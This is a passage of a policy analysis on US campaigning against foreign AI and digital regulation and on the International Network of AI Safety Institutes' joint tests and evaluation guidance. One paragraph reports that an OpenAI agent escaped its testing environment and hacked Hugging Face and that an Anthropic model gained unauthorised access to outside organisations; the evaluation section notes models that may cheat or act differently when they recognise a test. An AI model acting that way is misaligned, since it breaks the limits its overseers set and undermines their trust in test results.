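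A government with a strict AI law could sign this statement without contradicting itself. The AI Act lists support for innovation among its purposes, and its defenders argue that people are more willing to use AI they can trust. Helberg summarized the statement in stronger terms than its text. He said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National, but no signatory agreed to that wording.

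Thirty-five governments, including Japan, signed the Pax Silica AI declaration, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. India also signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), as did the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to Middle East AI News. *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the Emirati delegation's part in the summit. China did not sign. The State Department published the full list of signatories the next day, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

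The statement's signatories and the members of Pax Silica are different groups, although news reports sometimes confuse them. Bahrain, for instance, signed the statement without being a member. So belonging to Pax Silica does not show that a government has endorsed the American view of AI regulation.

### "Innovation sovereignty"

At the same summit, Helberg offered the slogan "innovation sovereignty" to compete with "digital sovereignty", the idea behind many European technology policies. He defined digital sovereignty as the belief that countries should build and control every layer of their technology within their own borders. He argues in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) that the real measure of sovereignty is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

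Under this idea, each country specialises in what it does best and relies on trusted partners for the rest. For example, the Netherlands might supply chip-making machines and Kazakhstan minerals, while American companies supply most of the leading AI models. Governments would help by making it easy for entrepreneurs to build and companies to invest. According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg saw Pax Silica as a way to shape an American alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact. He objected that the compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

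The economic part of the argument is sound. Few countries could afford to develop their own advanced chips, data centres and frontier models, and most would get worse products if they tried. But Helberg's definition of digital sovereignty omits the part that matters most for regulation, which is deciding what safety tests AI must pass. A government may want to make that decision even if it is happy to buy foreign AI. Innovation sovereignty leaves open who should decide, and a country that specialises in supplying minerals gains little influence over how an American laboratory trains its models.

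Helberg acknowledged some dangers from AI. The National quotes him as saying that Washington viewed them "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". He said this concern had led the United States to manage the release of its most advanced models carefully to protect its partners from attack, an account in which Washington still made the decisions about release.

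Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the summit that countries must "dispel the myth of AI global governance", and named the United Nations and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization as places where it was developing.

### A choice between Washington and Beijing

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Without naming China, the draft warned them that they could not belong to both the American-led group and China's rival framework. Stanciuc's article on the report quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft also described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment" and not merely a subscription.

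Kazakhstan had prompted the warning by joining Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework. It was the only country then known to have joined both. Washington had reason to worry about its loyalties because it has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. But Kazakhstan had broken no rule, because neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement is binding. The State Department's letter would have added a condition that countries had not accepted when they signed.

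The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether any government received the letter.

The draft suggests that the State Department cares more about its partners' ties to China than about their AI regulation. The department considered making partners choose between Washington and Beijing, but it had admitted the EU to Pax Silica without requiring it to give up the AI Act.

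The United States also held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. It made limiting regulatory burdens one of its themes for the year and hosted a G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September. The G20 works by consensus, so China or the EU, which is also a member, could block a joint text that criticised its own approach to AI. This makes the G20 less useful for this campaign than a group whose members Washington can choose.

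### Partners that keep their own rules

In June 2026 the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on behalf of the EU. It presented this as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU did not give up the AI Act in return, and it began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August as planned.

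Washington had good reasons to admit European members despite their rules. The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Dutch cooperation on that equipment matters more to a supply-chain group than Dutch agreement about AI regulation.

It is less certain whether the EU, Germany and the Netherlands also signed the AI Opportunity statement. The National lists all three as members of Pax Silica but does not identify the statement's signatories. Middle East AI News reports that every member signed. This is weak evidence, because it also gives the group 35 members, which is the number of signatories, and so may have confused the two.

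The statement has not bound the EU to weaken the AI Act, whether or not the three signed it. If they did, they endorsed "pro-growth" regulation while keeping the world's most detailed AI law, which would show how little the phrase requires. If they did not, the statement lacks the support of the main governments whose rules Washington wants to change.

The statement could have more effect in countries that have not yet written an AI law. Ministers who oppose regulation there, and companies that lobby against it, can now cite an international text that their government has signed. A country that hopes for American data centres or chips may also hesitate to pass rules that Washington dislikes, even if nothing forbids them. This influence is hard to measure because it would prevent laws from being proposed at all.

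The Dutch government soon endorsed a very different approach. In September 2026 it published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither the United States nor China took part, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The Commission, which had signed the EU up to an American-led group in June, was now supporting the kind of international oversight that Landau had dismissed as a myth at that group's summit.

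In November, the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reports that EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, its terms for superintelligence and the risks to their "regulatory autonomy". Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration in mid-November, but neither the EU nor any of its member states did. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK.

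| Document | Date | Who signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Seven founders; about two dozen members by June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands | AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 governments, including Japan, India and Bahrain | "Pro-growth" regulation, supply chains and investment |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Ten countries, none of them in the EU | Protection of sensitive AI technology |

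The new declaration is still fairly mild. Its signatories agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They will set up five working groups to coordinate this. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Yet fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed it. All seven founders did, along with India, Qatar and the UAE, which had joined in the first two months of 2026. The other members, including Kazakhstan and every EU participant, did not sign.

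## Has American pressure changed other countries' AI rules?

Since January 2025, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act, Britain has delayed an AI bill, and South Korea has put its general AI law into effect without fines for the first year. The US government campaigned against foreign digital rules throughout this period, but governments often postpone laws for reasons unrelated to foreign pressure.

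Evidence about the effect of American pressure is indirect, because nobody can observe what each government would have done without it. A government that planned a change before Trump took office probably had other reasons for it. If a government did give way to Washington, it would probably drop the rules that Washington disliked most. Public statements are less useful evidence, because ministers seldom admit to yielding and opponents of a change have a motive to blame the Americans. The effect is hardest to detect when a minister quietly decides not to propose a law.

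### Digital rules before and after February 2025

Giardini made the main attempt to measure the effect across many countries, using Digital Policy Alert, a database of governments' digital policies. The study compares the eight months before Trump's February 2025 memorandum on "overseas extortion" with the eight months after it. Total entries fell by about 4 per cent, from 2,428 to 2,328. Entries on direct taxes fell by more than half, and new restrictions on cross-border data flows by about a quarter. Among the data restrictions, binding laws and enforcement fell more than non-binding guidance.

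Giardini sees an emerging "chilling effect" in these numbers but presents them "without inferring causality". This caution is necessary because the study has no comparison group. If, for example, ten governments took steps towards digital taxes in the first period and four in the second, American threats could explain the drop, but so could several of the ten having already passed their taxes. Countries that export little to the United States, and so have less to fear from its tariffs, could serve as a comparison. If their activity fell just as much, the threats were probably not the main cause.

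The small drop in the total is a crude substitute for such a check. A general slowdown in digital policymaking cannot explain the fall in tax measures, though a cause specific to taxes still could. One such cause may be the budget calendar, since the first period included the whole autumn of 2024, when many governments present their budgets, while the second ended in October 2025. The comparison may also understate the effect, because governments could anticipate a change once Trump was elected in November 2024, and some of the effect may therefore fall in the "before" period.

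A count of entries is also a poor measure of how much policy changed, since it includes minor amendments as well as major laws. The published tax figure does not separate steps towards a tax from steps away from one. Velliet repeats the figures for taxes and data flows but takes them from Giardini, so both sources rely on the same count.

Giardini gives no figure for AI rules, but calls the effect on them "limited" and finds it mainly in international agreements such as the Technology Prosperity Deals. The individual cases are better evidence of the effect on domestic AI laws.

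### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and the Council agreed on its AI provisions in May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program launched in autumn 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, though most software changes too often for that.

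The package also loosened some rules. It took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and required the Commission to write AI requirements into the separate law on machines. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which no longer covers AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance. Since February 2025 companies had been obliged to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, is therefore not quite right to state that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

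But the EU did not postpone the bans or the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The EU also gave the AI Office more to supervise. When one corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now normally the only authority that supervises the system. National authorities still supervise such systems in some areas, including law enforcement, border management and finance.

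The AI Office began using its powers over general-purpose models within weeks of receiving them in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, about a week earlier than other reports do. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk.

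The EU AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The doubt is reasonable because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

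In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A regulator trying to placate Washington would be unlikely to raise the possibility of recalling American models.

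What the EU postponed also counts against the explanation that American pressure caused the delay. In its April 2025 letter, Washington asked for a pause of the whole Act, but its most specific complaint was about the code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU kept the chapter on those models on schedule and postponed rules that burden employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European. American firms also benefit, because they sell recruitment and medical software in Europe, but this was not the relief they needed most.

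The official reasons for the delay, that standards and national authorities were behind schedule, are credible. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the national standards body Danish Standards, also describes the delay as a way to give companies the standards before the requirements apply. The standards would have been late under any American president. But late standards are a reason to move a deadline, and they do not explain why the Omnibus also softens the duty on AI literacy.

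The political demand for lighter rules also predates Trump's return. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned of the EU falling behind in AI in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, its statement on adopting the Omnibus, the Council of the EU traces the changes to that report, to another by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, and to a meeting of EU leaders in October 2024. On 8 November 2024 the leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration. Trump had won the election three days earlier but would not take office for another ten weeks. Since then the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages on subjects that include farming, chemicals and defence, and the US government had no evident interest in most of them.

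Draghi later called for a pause in the AI Act. About 50 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, did the same in an open letter in July 2025, according to Velliet. In March 2025 the technology policy newsletter *How to navigate Washington and Brussels* attributed the Commission's rethink "almost exclusively" to internal pressures. But it appeared eight months before the Omnibus and before most of the American threats.

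EU officials deny that any other country influenced the Omnibus. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, an analysis from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, is sceptical and notes that large technology companies lobbied heavily for the Omnibus. The analysis also mentions rumours that American and EU officials were discussing amendments to the AI Act. More than 120 civil society groups called the package "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history".

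Corporate lobbying is a form of American influence distinct from government pressure. Google and Microsoft would have lobbied Brussels under any administration, and European companies wanted many of the same changes. The threat of tariffs may have made officials listen more closely. Velliet finds it hard to tell how much American influence and European priorities each contributed.

The postponement would probably have happened without American pressure, since the standards were late and European industry wanted more time. That pressure may have helped the proposal pass or lengthened the delay. If any official hoped the postponement would placate Washington, it did not. The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, and on the same day Trump announced a trade investigation over the EU's fines on American technology companies.

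### Britain's AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Velliet describes the planned bill as imposing security and intellectual property requirements on AI companies. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. Velliet still described the bill as delayed in her study, published in April 2026.

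Britain's delay of its AI bill is stronger evidence of American influence on an AI law than the Omnibus. The bill was aimed at frontier developers, most of which are American, and the reported reason for the delay was the government's relationship with Washington. But there is no known American demand that Britain drop the bill. British ministers seem to have guessed what Washington would dislike and acted without waiting for a threat.

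The evidence is limited because Velliet and Giardini both rely on press reports and the government also had domestic reasons to hesitate. It wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and it was in a bitter dispute with musicians, authors and publishers over the use of their work to train models. A bill that covered intellectual property would have brought that dispute into Parliament. The government never published the bill's text, so nobody can say how strict the law would have been.

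Britain was less accommodating about its digital services tax. Its 2025 Economic Prosperity Deal with the United States left the tax unchanged, as Giardini notes. A tax that already brings in money has defenders in the finance ministry, while an unpublished bill is easy to postpone. Delaying the AI bill matters for safety because, without a law, British testing of frontier models before release still depends on the developers' consent.

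### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Trump took office. The law took effect in January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

Washington had some ways to influence that decision. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States and South Korea promised that American companies would face no "unnecessary barriers" from Korean laws on digital services. Their examples were network usage fees and platform regulation, not AI. South Korea's Technology Prosperity Deal was more relevant to AI, as it included a promise to reduce "operational burdens" for technology companies. According to Giardini, the US Trade Representative reportedly signalled that it would open trade investigations if Korea pursued digital regulation.

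South Korea's grace period is weak evidence of a concession to the United States. It covers Korean companies as well as foreign ones, and Korean start-ups had wanted more time to prepare. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too small to matter much to OpenAI or Google. South Korea could have helped American developers more by exempting them from appointing a local representative or by narrowing the Act's duties, but it kept the law and put it into effect on schedule.

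### Concessions on digital taxes

American pressure has worked better against digital taxes than against AI rules. The tax cases show what a government tends to give up when it faces a tariff.

The clearest example is Canada, which repealed its 3 per cent tax in June 2025 so soon after Trump broke off trade talks that another explanation is unlikely. Pakistan suspended its 5 per cent tax on foreign digital firms in July.

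It is less clear whether American pressure led India to abolish its 6 per cent levy on digital advertising in April 2025. India had already abolished a 2 per cent levy on electronic commerce in 2024, while Biden was president, so the second repeal continued an existing policy, though the tariff threat may have hastened it. Brazil reportedly held back a digital tax bill during trade negotiations, then introduced it in July 2025 anyway.

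In October 2025, French members of parliament voted to raise the country's existing digital tax. Velliet reports that the government abandoned the increase because of pressure from the US Congress and administration. There is no official estimate of the lost revenue, but the amendment's author expected the increase to raise at least several hundred million euros and perhaps a few billion. US pressure did not get the tax repealed, and France kept it at its old rate.

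In its trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies. Its trade ministry then said this did not oblige it to abolish its 6 per cent tax on digital services, which raised about $387 million in 2024, because the tax did not discriminate. Canada, by contrast, gave up its digital services tax without first securing a deal.

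Digital taxes are easier to trade away than AI safety laws, partly because both sides can estimate their value in money. A finance minister can compare the revenue from a digital tax with the cost of a tariff on the country's exports, and the tariff will often cost more. Nobody can make the same calculation for a rule that requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. American success against digital taxes is therefore a poor guide to whether pressure will change AI safety laws.

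### Fines that came late, and a new levy

The Commission has adjusted the timing of its decisions to suit trade talks. In April 2025 it delayed its fines on Apple and Meta just before negotiations with Washington began. That September the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, intervened to delay a fine on Google, against the advice of the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera.

The Commission eventually imposed all three fines. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act. It fined Google €2.95 billion for distorting competition in online advertising, announcing the decision three days after Politico had reported the delay. In December it fined X €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) lists the grounds as X's paid verification badges, its opaque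 advertising library and the obstacles it created for researchers.

These four fines totaled €3.77 billion in a year when the EU was negotiating over tariffs on most of its exports to America. In her State of the Union speech that September, five days after the Google decision, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said, "Europe will always decide for itself." The fines, none of which was under the AI Act, make that claim fairly credible for competition and platform law, though the delays suggest that trade officials had some say over their timing.

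American arguments have had more success where a national politician takes them up. In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the Polish law to implement the Digital Services Act and compared the European rules to Orwellian censorship. Switzerland long delayed its draft platform law during its tariff negotiations, because "more important things come first", but eventually published it.

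By late 2026 the EU was moving towards the kind of tax that Washington had spent two years opposing. On 21 November European Council President António Costa proposed an EU-wide digital levy as part of the next long-term budget. The threshold would be a worldwide turnover of €750 million (Raw Story, *'Tide is turning'*, 2026, summarising a Politico report). The rate would be 3 per cent, and the trade association CCIA urged leaders to reject the levy (Stanciuc, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, 2026). After the leaders met on 26 November, von der Leyen said that it had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026).

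Five months earlier, Trump had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any EU country that planned such a tax. Diplomats told Politico that many governments were less wary of a clash since the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections. One gave another reason: "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" Washington had kept asking for more from governments that had already made concessions, which gave them less reason to give in to its threats.

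The levy may still fail for reasons that have little to do with American pressure. New sources of EU revenue need every member state's consent. Ireland and Malta oppose the levy, Sweden objects on principle to new EU-wide taxes, and Luxembourg has concerns. Germany is open to the idea. Ireland has its own interest in protecting the technology companies based there, though critics in Brussels may see another American victory if it blocks the levy.

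### The push for European technology

The American campaign has also strengthened the EU's effort to end its dependence on American and Chinese technology, which may cost American companies more than the AI Act does. Burwell and Propp (2026) conclude in *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Atlantic Council, that speeding up this effort has been the campaign's main effect so far. Velliet agrees. Digital sovereignty used to be mainly a French ambition, but in November 2025 France and Germany held a joint summit on it, and even governments with close ties to Washington had begun to worry about relying on American suppliers. The quarrel over regulation is only part of the cause, since American support for Europe's far right and the disputes over Greenland and Ukraine added to the worry.

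The AI Act lets American companies sell in Europe if they meet the same requirements as everyone else, but a rule reserving public contracts for European cloud or AI providers would exclude them from those contracts even if they complied. Costa's budget proposal would already favour European firms in defence purchases that the EU funds. Some members of the European Parliament also want to move enforcement of digital law from the Commission to an independent regulator, which would have no trade talks to protect.

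Buying less American technology would not necessarily lead Europe to adopt stricter AI safety rules. The chief executive of Mistral, the most obvious beneficiary of digital sovereignty in AI, signed the letter asking for a pause in the AI Act. If governments want a European competitor to OpenAI badly enough, they may decide to regulate it lightly. European companies also still need American chips, which gives Washington leverage that changes in procurement rules will not soon remove.

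The table lists the main cases, with the three AI laws first.

| Measure | American pressure | Outcome by December 2026 | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI:** EU rules for high-risk systems | Request to pause the AI Act; broader tariff threats over digital rules | Postponed by 12 to 16 months; some duties softened | Late standards and authorities; Draghi's criticism; European companies' call for a pause |
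| **AI:** EU rules for general-purpose models | Request to pause the Act and revise the code of practice | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026 | None needed, as the EU kept its timetable |
| **AI:** British AI bill | No known demand; ministers reportedly wanted to align with Washington | Delayed; no bill published by the time of Velliet's April 2026 study | Hopes for investment; dispute over copyright |
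| **AI:** South Korea's AI Basic Act | General promises in trade and technology deals | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Korean companies' need for time to prepare |
| **Platforms and competition:** EU fines on Apple, Meta, Google and X | Tariff threats and trade talks | Three fines delayed; all four imposed in 2025 | Legal review can also delay decisions |
| **Tax:** Canada's digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks | Dropped in June 2025 | None apparent |
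| **Tax:** India's levy on digital advertising | Tariff threats | Abolished in April 2025 | India had abolished a similar levy in 2024 |
| **Tax:** Brazil's digital tax bill | Trade negotiations | Reportedly delayed, then introduced in July 2025 | Unclear |
| **Tax:** Increase in France's digital tax | Warnings from Congress and the administration | Abandoned; the existing tax remains | Bargaining over the 2026 budget |

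## What has happened to the network of AI safety institutes?

The US government helped found the main forum for technical cooperation on AI safety in November 2024, three months before it began its campaign against foreign digital rules. It is still a member, but it led only the first of the group's three joint tests, and Britain now coordinates the work. In June 2026 the Trump administration told the American testing body to stop publishing reports on the models it examines.

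### The founding in San Francisco

The Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 20 and 21 November 2024. Joe Biden was still president, although Donald Trump had won the election two weeks earlier. A NIST fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US AI Safety Institute became the network's first chair.

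The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities for members: researching the risks of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, looking for shared ways to interpret the tests, and helping countries outside the group take part. Members only "plan" to do these things, and the statement repeatedly adds "as appropriate", so it does not oblige them to share their test results.

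The American hosts also wanted to avoid what NIST called "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The Biden administration was already worried about conflicting foreign rules, and saw this as a reason to work with other governments on safety.

The founders announced more than $11 million for research on how to identify synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices, and prevent its use for fraud and sexual abuse material. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia about $1.4 million a year, and the Knight Foundation $3 million. Two smaller funders added $1.25 million. The American contribution was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, for a wider programme on AI in developing countries. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear how much of the money the agency had spent.

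The members also agreed that AI risk assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other qualities, but they did not agree on what level of risk is unacceptable.

### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. Its members designed them to compare testing methods and warned against using the results to judge whether a model was fit for release.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
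|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Several unnamed models, open and closed |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | Ten | Nine |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Safeguards on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
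| American role | Joint leader | Comments and analysis on the hacking tasks | None listed |

In the first test, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model answered 96.4 per cent correctly in the American team's test and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean team's. The teams then exchanged code and logs, and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, the Singaporean score rose to 96.2 per cent.

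The gap was wider on the reading comprehension test, which included questions the text didn't answer to see whether the model would make something up. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step.

These benchmarks were easy and public, and the members knew that the best models had almost mastered two of them. The exercise still exposed a serious problem for regulators. If a law had set a limit of 93 per cent on the mathematics test, a difference in the testers' software would at first have put Llama above the limit in Washington and below it in Singapore.

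The second test checked whether safeguards work equally well across languages. According to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members translated 6,000 prompts and used an AI model to grade the responses. The automated grades looked similar in most languages, but speakers of each language found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. In a separate part of the test, the British team tested Mistral Large on hacking, with 800 attempts at one benchmark and 130,000 at another from France.

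The Network presented these results in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, at the time of the summit where Vance attacked excessive regulation. The report credits the United States with "input and analysis" on the hacking tasks. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the nine other members as participants, but not the United States. The two accounts are compatible because the Australian page describes the language tests. American specialists seem to have commented on the hacking results without running any tests.

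The members' third joint test covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed only about 40 per cent of the safety tests in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. The highest pass rates in an earlier joint test, which used conversations, were about 99 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed and the new dataset was small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for chatbots may not carry over to agents.

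The test also cast doubt on automated grading. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on such a judge could overestimate an agent's safety.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking part. They found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. They also found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

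Every member of the International Network except the United States took part in its third joint testing exercise, which UK AISI described as the Network's largest so far. The results came out in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Neither the Commission's page nor UK AISI's gives a reason for the American absence. The Trump administration had reorganised the American institute six weeks before the meeting, which might explain the absence, but the American role had already shrunk by February.

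### CAISI's two tasks

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

The safety work that the statement gives CAISI includes signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden vulnerabilities in the AI systems of America's adversaries. But the statement also directs CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The department also wants it to help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

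CAISI, which represents the United States in the Network, has instructions to resist some of its partners' laws. The conflict is sharpest with the EU, because its representative, the AI Office, is also a regulator. CAISI's staff may work with the AI Office to agree on how to test a model, knowing that the office can fine an American company that handles such tests badly.

This gives CAISI a reason to be careful about what it shares. A test result that helps the AI Office understand a model could also help it build a case against the developer. CAISI also has an interest in the Network's evaluation methods. The EU's code of practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and a regulator may look to the Network for examples of good practice. A demanding method could then become an expensive legal duty for developers. Even if CAISI never acts on these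 motives, its partners may wonder whether its technical objections are really commercial.

On the other hand, CAISI can protect American companies by helping the Network succeed. If ten governments accept the same methods, a developer may be able to run one set of tests for all of them. There is no public evidence that CAISI has weakened a Network text or withheld a result to protect a company. But NIST, which houses CAISI, openly promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group and promote practices that "reflect American values".

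### The name without "safety"

In early December 2025, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the network's new name reflects its "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep up with the technology. It doesn't mention that the name no longer includes the word "safety", a change MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

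The most relevant criticism concerns CAISI, which had dropped the word "safety" from its name six months earlier. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a shift in the government's priorities from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competition. The argument could also apply to the Network, since the United States, which hosted the meeting, had already made the same change at home.

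But Britain had also moved away from the word "safety", renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. There is also no public record of the United States demanding that the Network be renamed. The new name describes the group's main work quite accurately, since even under Biden the joint tests were exercises in measurement.

The group's stated purpose changed. In 2024 the members wrote about understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm. After San Diego they wrote mostly about building trust and supporting "confident adoption". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists "risk models" among the unsettled questions. A risk model is a theory of how what a test measures could lead to real harm, for example how skill at finding software flaws could lead to an attack on a hospital. Some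 participants correctly pointed out that many tests only compare performance and don't try to measure risk. Even so, a group founded to study AI safety had not settled whether its tests should start from a possible harm.

The members did agree in San Diego that testers should state the purpose of an evaluation in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, a lesson from the earlier joint tests.

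### The Seoul guidance

In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models they did not develop, and covers only tests that a computer can grade.

For example, such an evaluator might want to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. Under the guidance, it first defines the skill and chooses a suitable benchmark. It should check that the questions are hard enough to distinguish between good models, and consider whether the model might have seen them in training.

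The next step is "capability elicitation", which means finding the instructions and settings that bring out the model's real ability. The teams in the first joint test had diverged at this step. The evaluator should tune the instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another. With 200 questions, it might use four for a first look, about 146 for tuning and the last 50 for the score, though the exact split matters less than keeping the sets separate. Tuning and scoring on the same questions could produce instructions that suit those questions unusually well, which would make the score too high.

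The evaluator then starts with small trial runs, keeps complete logs and reads some transcripts. It should look for signs that the model cheated, perhaps by finding the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades.

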